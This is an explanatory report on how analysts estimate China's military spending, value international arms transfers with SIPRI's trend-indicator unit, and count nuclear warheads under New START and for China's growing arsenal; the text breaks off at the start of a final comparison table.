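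China publishes no comparable budget for its coast guard. Tian and Su started from other researchers' estimate of 11.2 billion yuan a year for 2011–15 and counted half of it, because many of the ships have few or no weapons and do civilian work. They then raised the amount in line with the IISS's yearly list of coast guard ships, which they say grew by an average of 16 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019. Repeating this step gives about 10.1 billion yuan for 2019, not their figure of 11.1 billion.

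The difference hardly matters in a total of 1,660 billion, but the growth rate is doubtful. The IISS list gained 145 vessels in 2016, 120 of them coastal patrol craft, a class that had no entries the year before. The IISS may have just changed what it listed.

Research and development is the largest addition to the official budget and the one with the weakest basis. A 2010 Chinese white paper stated that the defence budget included military research, but SIPRI thinks that the central government's science budget provides additional funding. It relies on work by the science policy researchers Yutao Sun and Cong Cao. Between 2011 and 2014, civilian agencies disclosed how much of the science budget they received. SIPRI assumes that the rest went to agencies with military or security roles and that 90 per cent of it paid for military work. It estimates other years from the growth of central science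 spending.

Outsiders cannot check the 90 per cent share, and SIPRI describes figures for this item as "educated guesswork". If the true share were 50 per cent, the item would fall from 172.6 billion yuan to 96 billion, and the whole estimate would fall by about 5 per cent. If the white paper was right and the budget covered all military research, the total would be about 1,490 billion yuan, or 1.23 times the official budget.

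SIPRI estimated only 11 per cent of its total, the 184 billion yuan for research, the coast guard and arms imports. The Chinese government published the other 89 per cent, so SIPRI's main contribution is to add up amounts that China reports in different places.

SIPRI's estimate depends on what China publishes, and China has restricted some of the economic and financial data it used to release. For 2020, SIPRI had to project spending on the armed police and on demobilisation from the growth of other budgets.

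SIPRI leaves out costs that it cannot document, such as those of the runways, hangars and radar stations China has built on artificial islands in the South China Sea. One public cost figure came from a Philippine news story based on a Chinese article that is no longer available, and another from a post on a Chinese platform with a poor reputation. Two IISS researchers used the Philippine story to estimate a cost of $1 billion per island per year. Tian and Su added nothing for the islands, and accept that their construction figure is probably too low, by between a few hundred million and a few billion yuan.

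### Why the revision lowered the total

SIPRI's old method came from a 1999 study by the political scientist Shaoguang Wang, and some of its assumptions no longer held. The armed police used to include units that fought fires, mined gold and guarded forests. A reform that began in 2017 moved these units to civilian authorities, and spending on the force fell by 40 per cent between 2018 and 2019. SIPRI had projected its old figure for 2019 from earlier spending, so it missed the fall. Tian and Su also lowered the figures for earlier years to exclude spending on the civilian work.

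SIPRI's figure for military construction was plainly wrong. Wang had assumed that 5 per cent of government construction was military, based on data from 1949 to 1979. After China stopped publishing the construction series in 2006, SIPRI raised its figure every year in line with economic growth, and by 2019 it had reached 69.4 billion yuan. Although the method was public, the error lasted for years, until Tian and Su found the finance ministry's own figure of 96 million yuan.

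Wang had more reason to add arms imports to the official budget than someone estimating China's 2019 spending would. In 1991 and 1992 China signed contracts with Russia worth about $2 billion, while its official budget seemed to allow only about $3.6 billion a year for all equipment. By 2019 the budget allowed at least about $60 billion, and China made nearly all its own weapons. Tian and Su also noticed that almost every Western publication that placed imports outside the budget either cited Wang or took the point for granted, so several estimates may have agreed only because they shared a source.

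The revision changed SIPRI's estimate of the level of spending much more than the trend. From 2010 to 2019, spending grew 2.27 times according to the official budget, 2.30 times on SIPRI's old method and 2.32 times on its new one. These figures are close partly because the official budget makes up almost three-quarters of the new total, but their agreement still supports SIPRI's advice to use the series mainly to follow one country over time.

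### The rival estimates

CSIS lists China's official military budget for 2024 as about $231 billion, alongside estimates of $313.7 billion from SIPRI and $325 billion from the IISS. The Pentagon said in 2025 that real spending might be 32 to 63 per cent above the official budget, which would make it about $305 billion to $377 billion for 2024.

These estimates used to be much further from the official figure. In 2002 the Pentagon reported that China might be spending four or more times its announced budget. Tian and Su see the narrower gap as a sign that China has moved more of its military costs into the budget. SIPRI's figure is not always the lowest outside estimate. For 2019 the Pentagon estimated $200 billion, $40 billion less than SIPRI's revised figure.

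Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute in Washington, is among those who put Chinese military spending at around $700 billion. Her *China's Hidden Military Spending* cites the example of the coast guard, whose hundreds of ships include former navy corvettes that still carry a 76-millimetre gun. She is right that such ships do military work, and SIPRI began to count them for the same reason. But counting all coast guard spending instead of half would have added only about 11 billion yuan in 2019, less than 1 per cent of the total.

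The high estimates depend much more on how analysts convert yuan into dollars. The Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* argues that plain currency conversion ignores how much cheaper goods and services are in China. SIPRI converts at market exchange rates, so its dollar figure does understate what China gets for some of its spending, such as soldiers' pay.

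### From $232 billion to $700 billion

A purchasing power parity (PPP) is an exchange rate based on what money buys in each country. If a haircut costs 40 yuan in China and $20 in the United States, the PPP for haircuts is 2 yuan to the dollar, regardless of the market exchange rate. The World Bank publishes PPPs for whole economies and for particular kinds of goods.

*Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) uses separate purchasing power parity rates for personnel, operations and equipment, and estimates China's 2024 military spending at $471 billion. The first three rows below come from the paper's figures. The last two convert the same spending in yuan at other rates the paper discusses.

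| Step | Billion yuan | Yuan per dollar | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the market rate | 1,670 | 7.2 | 232 |
| Add spending outside the budget | 2,396 | 7.2 | 333 |
| Convert each kind of spending at a suitable rate | 2,396 | 5.1 on average | 471 |
| Convert everything at the economy-wide PPP | 2,396 | 4.2 | 570 |
| As above, but convert 218 billion yuan of pay at 1.2 | 2,396 | 3.4 on average | 700 |

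Wider scope adds $101 billion, and the choice of exchange rate can add another $367 billion for the same spending in yuan. The last row shows how sensitive the result is to that choice, but it does not reconstruct anyone's estimate. The rate of 1.2 comes from a 2019 study by the economist Peter Robertson, who derived it indirectly from the share of wages in the economy. Applying it to 9 per cent of the spending raises the total from $570 billion to $700 billion.

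Fravel and colleagues think that this rate greatly exaggerates China's advantage. They compared the basic monthly pay of sergeants, which is about $2,730 in the US Army and 7,300 yuan in China, and got a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar. They also doubt that the sergeants are comparable, because American sergeants have longer careers and do work that the Chinese armed forces give to officers. Robertson lowered his own estimates in 2022 and 2023, but the revisions attracted less attention than the original estimates.

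Fravel and colleagues' treatment of equipment is easier to dispute. In the World Bank's data for 2017, the PPP for machinery and equipment was 9.3 yuan to the dollar, while the market exchange rate was 6.8. By this measure, equipment costs more in China than in the United States. They attribute this to China's dependence on imported technology, trade barriers, and the cost of learning to make advanced products at home. But the category covers goods such as machine tools, computers and motor vehicles, so it may be a poor guide to the price of a warship from China's large shipyards.

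Equipment took 41 per cent of the official budget in 2017. If its share was the same in 2024, converting equipment spending at the economy-wide rate instead of 9.3 would add about $90 billion to the estimate. The authors accept that there is a case for using the market rate for equipment.

They also object that many high estimates broaden the definition of military spending for China alone. A 2020 Heritage Foundation study used a SIPRI figure for China that included research spending outside the official budget, but excluded research from the American figure. It concluded that China's spending was 87 per cent of America's. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have counted China's programmes for combining civilian and military industry, but not similar American spending.

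Counting more kinds of military spending makes little difference to the comparison between China and the United States if the same items are added for both. China's official budget for 2024 was 28 per cent of the Pentagon's $825 billion. When veterans' benefits, the coast guard and similar items are included for both countries, China's spending is 25 to 27 per cent of America's at the market exchange rate, and 36 to 38 per cent using the paper's purchasing power parities.

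As a further check, Fravel and colleagues argue that a country spending $700 billion a year would have more modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and naval tonnage than China has. This is useful evidence, but it compares yearly spending with weapons that each country has built up over decades. A country that raised its spending recently would still have a smaller force.

### Pricing Chinese weapons at American costs

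Another approach starts from the weapons instead of the budget. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimated that China spent $158 billion on military procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (4 December 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement* adds that, in the group's data, China first outspent the Pentagon in 2022, by $3 billion.

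*China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) reports that the study estimated what the United States would have to pay for comparable systems. The consultancy's founder, Jackie Deal, said the study did not convert Chinese spending into dollars. China told the UN that equipment took 36.6 per cent of its military spending in 2022. The same share of the official 2024 budget would be about $85 billion. The consultancy's figure is nearly twice that, although the Chinese category also includes some research and repairs.

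American prices are a reasonable way to judge how much equipment China is getting, but they do not show what China paid. If American shipyards became more expensive, China's estimated procurement would rise even if it built the same ships. The $6 billion lead is only 4 per cent of the total, so a slightly lower price for Chinese ships or missiles would remove it.

The CIA used the same approach for the Soviet Union, for which it had no usable national accounts. Analysts observed Soviet equipment and activities and estimated what they would cost in the United States. The agency also made estimates in roubles. In 1976 it roughly doubled these and raised its estimate of the military's share of Soviet output from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent.

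The CIA had mostly learned that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had assumed, so that each weapon cost more roubles to make. It had not discovered twice as many weapons, so its dollar estimates changed little. Many people in Washington took the revision as evidence of a greater threat, but it could equally have meant that the Soviet economy was under greater strain. Fravel and colleagues note that the CIA prepared three different estimates of Soviet spending for different purposes, such as judging how well the country could fight a foreign war.

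### What Chinese officials and scholars say

China's defence ministry has described its spending as "open, transparent, reasonable and appropriate". According to *特朗普：中国军费创新高，美国会两院须批准1.5万亿美元军事预算* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, a ministry spokesperson said that defence spending had long been below 1.5 per cent of China's GDP, less than the world average and the 2 per cent that NATO countries generally exceed. The spokesperson said that the spending increases served only to protect China's sovereignty, security and development.

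SIPRI's estimate is 1.7 per cent of GDP for 2025. The two figures are consistent because the ministry was describing the official budget, which would be about 1.2 per cent of GDP on SIPRI's ratio. The ministry's comparison with NATO also holds on SIPRI's higher figure. But a share of GDP measures the burden on an economy, and China's neighbours have more reason to care about total spending, which SIPRI estimates rose by 62 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025.

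Some Chinese experts have questioned whether the official budget is complete, according to Tian and Su. Chinese scholars also did much of the work behind SIPRI's estimate, starting with Wang's 1999 study.

### Who uses SIPRI's figure

CSIS discusses the rival estimates but uses SIPRI's data for its own comparisons between countries. CBS News reported SIPRI's totals for both countries alongside the consultancy's procurement figures, and Fravel and colleagues used SIPRI's data to check some of their own. SIPRI's series is free, goes back to 1989 for China, and covers most other countries under one definition.

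For many purposes, SIPRI's estimate of Chinese spending need not be exact. SIPRI estimates that the United States spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025. If its Chinese figure were 10 per cent too low, the ratio would still be about 2.6. The figure is less suitable for comparing how much each country can buy, because price differences could change the ratio far more.

SIPRI cares how people use its numbers. In an older comment, when SIPRI's estimate was a little over 50 per cent above China's official budget, a SIPRI researcher acknowledged "a substantial margin of error" but was very sceptical of estimates of double the budget or more. The researcher also wrote that China's increases "should not be overdramatized", which is a political judgement that does not follow from the figures.

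American politicians have often preferred higher figures. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress in 2021 that the Russian and Chinese budgets together exceeded the American one "if all the cards are put on the table". In December 2026 President Trump wrote that China was spending "over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies", while urging Congress to approve $1.5 trillion for the American armed forces. *Trump Overstates China’s Military Spending by Over 10x in Defense Push* (2026), by the fact-checking site Crosscheck, found that the figure was 7 to 14 times credible estimates.

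## SIPRI's common unit for dissimilar weapons

SIPRI uses its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV), to total the deliveries in its Arms Transfers Database, which covers international transfers of major weapons since 1950. Military budgets can be added up in money, but arms deliveries have no such common unit. If a country receives a frigate, 200 missiles and four used fighter aircraft in a year, SIPRI has to decide how many missiles equal a frigate before it can total them.

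The database lists each known deal, with the supplier, recipient, weapon type, and numbers ordered and delivered. SIPRI compiles it from open sources such as trade journals, company reports and the UN Register. Sam Perlo-Freeman, who worked at SIPRI until 2016, wrote for the World Peace Foundation that SIPRI's researchers have used photographs of military parades on enthusiasts' blogs to confirm a delivery. The researchers can track ships and large aircraft fairly easily, but they often have to guess how many missiles or light armoured vehicles arrived in a given year.

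### Why SIPRI does not use prices

SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* gives three reasons why adding up what buyers paid, though simpler, does not work. Governments keep many prices secret. A published price usually covers a whole package, including spare parts, ammunition and training. Outsiders rarely know about the discounts and loans that came with a deal.

*Measuring International Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Bromley and Simmel, 2012) gives two German examples of why price is a poor measure of the weapons transferred. A contract to build 345 German-designed helicopters in the United States was worth $3 billion, but $2 billion of that paid for 20 years of support. Chile bought 146 used Marder infantry fighting vehicles for €7.3 million, or €50,000 each. A weapon that a government gives away as military aid has no price, although it may be as useful to the recipient as one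 it bought.

### From production cost to a yearly total

SIPRI starts with a core set of weapons whose unit production costs are public. According to Perlo-Freeman, most of them are American, and SIPRI converts their costs into constant 1990 prices. It assumes that cost roughly reflects a weapon's value as a military resource. On this assumption, a $10 million combat aircraft has twice the resource value of a $5 million one, and a $100 million submarine has ten times the resource value of the $10 million aircraft.

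SIPRI then compares every other weapon with the core weapon that most resembles it. It looks at weight, speed, range and payload, and then at features such as electronics, engines, armament and materials. It chooses a core weapon from the same period, so it doesn't compare a 1970s fighter with one built last year.

SIPRI then adjusts for condition. A weapon that another armed force has already used gets 40 per cent of the value of a new one, or 66 per cent if the supplier significantly refurbished or modified it before delivery. The volume of a delivery is *n* × *v* × *c*, where *n* is the number of items delivered that year, *v* is the value of one new item and *c* is the condition factor (1, 0.66 or 0.4). A country's exports for the year are the sum of these volumes. SIPRI illustrates the method with four deliveries from 2025.

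| Delivery in 2025 | Number | Value of one new item (million TIV) | Condition | Volume (million TIV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 fighters, United States to Qatar | 6 | 75 | 1 | 450 |
| Used Rafale fighters, France to Croatia | 4 | 55 | 0.4 | 88 |
| Aircraft engines, United Kingdom to the United Arab Emirates | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| K-9 guns, built in Australia under a South Korean licence | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 9 |

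SIPRI lists certain major components separately when they come from a different supplier, as it did with the engines for tanker aircraft from France. It subtracts their value from that of the aircraft, ship or vehicle to avoid counting it twice. It gives the guns built under licence in Australia the same value as guns shipped from South Korea. Until 2006 it tried to adjust for the buyer's share of the work under such licences, but it stopped because the margins of error were large.

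The Croatian total depends heavily on the 40 per cent rule. If a used weapon counted for 50 per cent of a new one, each Rafale would be worth 27.5 million TIV and the delivery 110 million instead of 88 million. The American delivery to Qatar would then be 4.1 times as large as the French one, down from 5.1. If France had refurbished the aircraft enough to qualify for the 66 per cent rate, the delivery would have counted for 145 million.

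No single percentage fits every used weapon, and SIPRI accepts that "there may be huge differences" between them. Someone also has to judge whether a refurbishment was significant. In 2011 Germany delivered 59 refurbished Leopard tanks to Singapore, which Holtom and colleagues valued at about 156 million TIV. The tanks would have counted for about 94 million as ordinary used tanks.

SIPRI applies any change of method to every year back to 1950. Otherwise the arms trade would have seemed to grow in the 1980s, when SIPRI added radars to the database, and again in 2006, when it added gun turrets. These revisions make old publications out of date. The release of 9 March 2026 replaced all earlier transfer data, so a reader cannot compare one year in an old yearbook with another year in the current database.

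### Shares and trends

SIPRI recommends the unit for tracking trends and for comparing countries' shares of world exports or imports. Tracking trends is the safer use, because an error in a weapon's value often affects earlier and later figures equally.

An error in valuing all Russian weapons by the same proportion could change Russia's rank among exporters but not the trend in its exports. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) ranks Russia third for 2021–25, with 6.8 per cent of world exports, just ahead of Germany with 5.7 per cent and China with 5.6 per cent. If the correct values for all Russian weapons were 20 per cent lower, Russia's share would be about 5.5 per cent and it would rank fifth. Its exports would still have fallen by 64 per cent since 2016–20, because the correction would lower both periods by the same proportion. The trend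 would be wrong only if the error affected some Russian weapons more than others and the mix of exports had changed.

A unit that isn't based on price is particularly useful for measuring Ukraine's arms imports. George and colleagues found that Ukraine received 9.7 per cent of the world's arms imports, measured in TIV, in 2021–25, more than any other country and up from 0.1 per cent in the previous five years. According to SIPRI's *International arms transfers*, at least 36 states supplied these weapons, mostly as aid. A record of sales would therefore have missed much of the supply. The estimate still has weaknesses, because many of the donated weapons were second-hand, which makes Ukraine's total depend on the 40 per cent rule, and because the United States became more secretive about its deliveries in 2025.

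SIPRI groups the data into five-year periods because a few large deliveries can distort a single year. German exports, for instance, fell from 2.5 billion TIV in 2010 to 1.2 billion in 2011. However, five-year periods are slower to show recent changes. Natalie Goldring, who follows the arms trade at the United Nations for the Acronym Institute, told the news agency IPS that sharp political swings are hard to capture even with five-year periods.

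Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British group that wants to end the trade, reports a gap of this kind. Its *UK arms exports in 2024* (2026) reports that the value of UK single export licences rose by 86 per cent in 2024, while UK exports in TIV were 1.4 per cent lower in 2020–24 than in 2019–23. Both figures can be right, because a licence permits a delivery that may come years later or never, and the two five-year periods share four years.

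### Reading the unit as dollars

SIPRI warns against comparing TIV figures with GDP, military budgets or sales, because TIV figures do not measure what a buyer paid or how heavily its purchases burdened its economy. They do not measure fighting power either, since an F-16 has the same value whoever flies it. Like the UN Register's import and export figures, they exclude weapons that a country designs and builds for itself, so the 72 per cent fall in China's imports between 2016–20 and 2021–25 does not mean that China acquired fewer weapons.

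People nevertheless often mistake the unit for money. Kuek Ser's news graphic *Global arms transfers since the end of the Cold War, 1992-2016* (2017) describes it as "expressed in US dollar at constant 1990 prices". IndexMundi's *Arms exports (SIPRI trend indicator values)*, which republishes World Bank data, has a similar label. The mistake is understandable, since the values of the core weapons do start out as 1990 dollars. TIV and dollar figures are also sometimes close. Germany's exports in 2011 came to 1.2 billion TIV, while the US Congressional Research Service estimated $1.6 billion and the German government reported $1.65 billion for a narrower class of weapons. Holtom and colleagues, who give the TIV figure, call the match pure coincidence.

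Reading TIV as dollars can overstate or understate the value of arms transfers. Germany delivered seven of Chile's used Marders in 2011, and SIPRI valued them at 4.9 million TIV. At the contract's average price, the seven cost about $455,000 in total, so reading TIV as dollars would overstate their price more than tenfold. For the world as a whole, it would probably understate the value of the trade. SIPRI recorded about 31 billion TIV of deliveries in 2017, while its separate total of governments' financial data for 2020 was at least $112 billion. Part of the gap comes from the services and smaller items that governments include in their figures.

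Monetary values are not necessarily more reliable than SIPRI's common unit. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Just how big is the international arms trade?*, two parts of the US government valued the world arms trade in 2014 at $54.1 billion and $188 billion, mainly because they counted US exports differently.

The British government had no official figures for the value of arms that British companies delivered, so it commissioned an estimate from the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics. In *Estimating the level of UK defence exports on a deliveries basis*, Lee, Zagdanski and colleagues (2022) used SIPRI's delivery dates and TIV figures to spread the known value of export orders over later years. They estimated deliveries at £8.9 billion for 2017. This method is more defensible than treating TIV as dollars, because the money came from the orders and SIPRI supplied only the proportions.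 But it still assumes that a British ship with ten times the TIV of a batch of missiles also costs about ten times as much, which Lee and colleagues list among their main uncertainties.

### Unpublished weights

Perlo-Freeman's main criticism, made in 2018, is that outsiders cannot see how SIPRI chooses its values. SIPRI publishes no full list of them. A reader can work most of them out from the database by dividing a delivery's value by the number of items, but this does not show why SIPRI chose a given value. One staff member made the decisions, and nobody inside or outside SIPRI had formally reviewed them since the early 2000s.

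Perlo-Freeman noted that SIPRI gave Russia's Su-30MK the same value as the American F-35 fighter. For 2021, SIPRI valued an F-35 at 55 million TIV, the same as a Rafale, while the F-15s in its 2025 example are worth 75 million each. The F-15 is larger and can carry more weapons, but the F-35 is much harder to detect by radar. Which should count for more depends on how much importance SIPRI gives to payload and to stealth. SIPRI has not published its reasoning on this, although it did so for Chinese military spending.

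SIPRI says it keeps a record of its sources and estimates in the database but does not publish it. It also admits that the official cost of a core weapon may include money for other projects or a subsidy to keep a factory open. Perlo-Freeman still considers the TIV the best available measure of arms transfers because it starts from actual production costs. That is a fair defence of the core values, but a weaker one for the Russian and Chinese weapons that SIPRI has to value by comparison.

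### What the database leaves out

SIPRI covers more than the UN Register, including tanker aircraft and long-range radars, but it leaves out small arms, trucks, most ammunition, repairs and most components because it considers public information too poor to track them. These omissions can hide important trade. CAAT says that British companies make 15 per cent of each F-35 and that these parts are almost certainly Britain's most significant arms export to Israel. SIPRI assigns most such parts no trend-indicator value (TIV), whatever they cost.

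Technology transfer is even harder to fit into the method. SIPRI counts every foreign fighter that a country builds under licence at full value, but it counts nothing when a country buys technical help to design its own fighter, although this may strengthen the country more in the long run. The rule on components captures some of this dependence on foreign technology. In 2021 Russia delivered 200 engines for bombers and transport aircraft that China had designed and built itself, and SIPRI valued them at 600 million TIV, more than the six F-15s for Qatar. No comparable rule covers software, so a new guided missile adds to the total, but the update that lets an older aircraft fire it does not.

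SIPRI has changed its rules for drones several times. According to an older SIPRI page, *Coverage*, it counted only reconnaissance and surveillance drones weighing at least 20 kilograms when loaded. By the time of the 2021 examples, it also counted other drones that met the same minimum weight. It has since raised the minimum to 150 kilograms, which excludes many small reusable drones, and it now treats drones that destroy themselves in an attack as missiles. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* notes that better guidance, propulsion and payloads are making these drones more like short-range missiles.

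The new rules specify which drones count, but not what value a cheap one should get. SIPRI valued a new Leopard 2A4 tank at 4 million TIV. A small attack drone would get a tiny fraction of that because it is light and costs little to make. The low value is reasonable as a measure of the resources one country transfers to another. But SIPRI also assumes that a weapon's cost roughly reflects its military value, which is harder to defend when cheap drones can destroy expensive tanks.

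## Nuclear arsenals: treaty declarations and outside estimates

Public data on nuclear arsenals come mainly from treaties and a small group of researchers. The United States and Russia declared part of their forces to each other under a series of treaties, the last of which expired in February 2026. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists and SIPRI estimate the arsenals of all nine nuclear-armed states, including China, which has never disclosed how many warheads it has.

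### Declarations under New START

The last treaty, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. START I, signed in 1991, had counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. Under New START, the two sides exchanged lists of the number of warheads on each missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

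They updated their figures twice a year. Each missile and bomber also had its own identifier, which allowed them to track it from production to dismantlement, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. An inspector could read the identifier on a missile and look it up in the shared database. If the missile wasn't in the database, or was listed at another base, the declaration was wrong or out of date.

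Between the half-yearly exchanges, each side notified the other of changes. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 25,017 notifications, an average of nearly six a day over 12 years, and 328 on-site inspections before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

In one type of inspection, inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host country could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors still had to be able to count them. Each side could carry out up to ten of these inspections a year. If a country had put extra warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles.

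### One warhead for each bomber

The *New START Treaty* counted the warheads actually loaded on each deployed missile, but it counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. A literal count for bombers would have been close to zero, because their nuclear weapons are normally kept in storage, often at the same base. Negotiators could also defend a lenient rule by arguing that bombers take hours to reach their targets and can turn back.

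The rule nevertheless left many weapons uncounted. A B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the United States has about 805 weapons for 65 nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia 586 for 60. When the treaty was new, the Federation of American Scientists (2010) called the counting rule "fake" because it left room under the ceiling for more warheads on missiles.

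The rule is one reason why published totals for the American arsenal differ so widely.

| American total | Warheads | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty declaration, March 2023 | 1,419 | Warheads on missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber |
| Deployed, 2026 estimate | 1,770 | Warheads on missiles, weapons at bomber bases, and bombs in Europe |
| Military stockpile, 2026 estimate | 3,700 | Deployed warheads and those in reserve |
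| Total inventory, 2026 estimate | 5,042 | The stockpile and retired warheads awaiting dismantlement |

The treaty declaration of 1,419 deployed warheads is consistent with the researchers' estimate. They estimate that about 1,370 warheads are on missiles, and adding one for each of roughly 50 deployed bombers gives 1,420. In their own total, instead of counting one per bomber, they add 300 weapons at bomber bases and 100 bombs in Europe. The match does not independently confirm their estimate, because they used treaty data to make it.

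### What ended in 2023 and 2026

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but Russia promised to keep to the treaty's main limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia stopped sending data, notifications and recordings of missile tests, and that the United States then did the same. The United States last published its treaty totals in May 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, though Washington was calling for a "modernized" agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

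The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but they can no longer check how many warheads are on a missile. Kristensen and Korda estimate that, without building any launchers, Russia could add about 200 stored warheads to its land-based missiles and the United States about 400. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, as saying that her country's deployments had for years been "laid bare to the other side".

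Some narrower arrangements do not depend on New START. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other of long-range missile launches, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue. These notices give the time and place of a launch but not the size of an arsenal. Both countries also send the IAEA yearly figures on civilian plutonium. China used to send them too, but its most recent declaration covers 2016.

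### Building a total for China

The Federation's researchers publish their estimates in the Nuclear Notebook, a column that has run in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists since 1987. For each type of weapon, they estimate the number of launchers, the share of those launchers with a nuclear role, and the number of warheads per launcher. They multiply the three and add any warheads they think the country has made for launchers not yet in service. Reloads, the spare missiles a launcher can fire after its first, may need warheads too.

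*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China had about 600 warheads. The 2026 edition raises the figure to 620. The table follows the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

| Weapon | Launchers | Main assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 intermediate-range missile | 300 | One-third have a nuclear role | 100 |
| DF-5A and DF-5C missiles in silos | 11 | One warhead each | 11 |
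| DF-5B missiles in silos | 12 | Five warheads each | 60 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG mobile missiles | 104 | One warhead each | 104 |
| DF-31B missiles in the new silo fields | 320 | China has made about half the warheads it will need | 150 |
| DF-41 mobile missiles | 28 | Three warheads each | 84 |
| JL-3 missiles on six submarines | 72 | One warhead each | 72 |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | One warhead each | 20 |
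| Weapons about to enter service | – | Some warheads already made | 19 |
| Total | | | 620 |

Satellite images provide much of the evidence on launchers. The researchers arrived at 28 DF-41 launchers, for example, by counting garages at missile bases. Images are much less useful for the assumptions about warheads, which can change the total substantially. If China had made only 100 warheads for the new silos and put one on each DF-41, the total would fall to 514. If it had a warhead for every silo and half the DF-26 launchers were nuclear, the total would rise to 840. The estimate also assumes no reloads. One nuclear reload for each of 100 DF-26 launchers would bring the higher total to 940.

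The supply of fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a warhead, limits how many warheads a country can build. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, estimates that China has 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, give or take 0.6 tonnes, and that it stopped making more in 1991. If a warhead takes 4 kilograms, 2.9 tonnes is enough for 725 warheads, and the upper estimate of 3.5 tonnes is enough for 875. A total of 840 warheads would therefore be possible only if China's stock is near the upper estimate, and 940 would take more plutonium than that.

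The limit depends on the assumption of 4 kilograms per warhead, and a design that used 3 would allow a third more warheads. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that fissile material constrains China less than many analysts assume. China is also building reactors that could produce more plutonium.

States seldom turn all their fissile material into weapons, so dividing a state's stock by the amount in one warhead usually overestimates its arsenal. SIPRI blames this method for common estimates that Israel has 200 to 400 warheads. SIPRI itself estimates 90, based partly on leaked intelligence and on the aircraft and missiles Israel could use to deliver them. For North Korea, SIPRI estimates that the country has material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled about 60.

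### The Georgetown estimate of 2011

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, and his students finished a long study of the tunnels that China's missile forces had dug. Chinese media had reported that the tunnels totalled about 5,000 kilometres. The study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, while the Federation estimated about 240. The press covered the study widely, and Congress later ordered a report on the tunnels.

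Specialists accepted that the tunnels existed but rejected the figure of 3,000 warheads. At 4 kilograms of plutonium each, that many would need 12 tonnes, about four times what the International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks China has. China also had far too few missiles and aircraft to deliver them. Critics traced the high numbers to an internet post from the 1990s, which later writers had repeated without checking its source.

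The tunnels were weak evidence of a large arsenal. A country with few missiles has a strong reason to hide them, because an enemy might otherwise destroy them all in one attack. Tunnels could conceal weapons from satellites, as Karber said, and outside researchers could not prove that the tunnels held no weapons. But any hidden weapons would still have needed plutonium. When the Pentagon first published a count in 2020, it put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s.

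### Outside researchers find the silo fields

Ten years after the Georgetown study, outside researchers found that China really was expanding its nuclear force. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, working with the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, used images from the commercial satellite company Planet to identify a field of missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the desert of north-western China. About a month later, Korda and Kristensen reported a second field near Hami. In August Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's university, identified a third near Ordos.

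The domes that China had put over the silos to hide the work helped researchers find them. Kristensen had already described similar structures at a missile training area, so the others knew what to look for. Later images showed silos at the sites, which some commentators in China had suggested were wind farms. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. The command had probably known about the fields but had not published their locations.

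The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists 120 silos at Hami, 110 at Yumen and 90 in the third field. With one warhead per silo, the three fields would need 320 warheads, more than the roughly 290 that Zhang says China had in total in 2019. But China could leave some silos empty, so that an enemy would have to attack all of them to be sure of destroying the missiles.

Researchers counted China's missile silos within weeks, but five years later they still did not know how many missiles were inside. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles. Korda (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial images to confirm this. He thought the Pentagon might be relying on human sources or intercepted communications.

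### Comparing estimates with official figures

The United States published the size of its nuclear stockpile in 2010, 2021 and 2024, after the Federation of American Scientists had estimated it. The estimates appear in Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* and in the Federation's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* and *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*.

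| Official count | Estimate | Official figure | Error |
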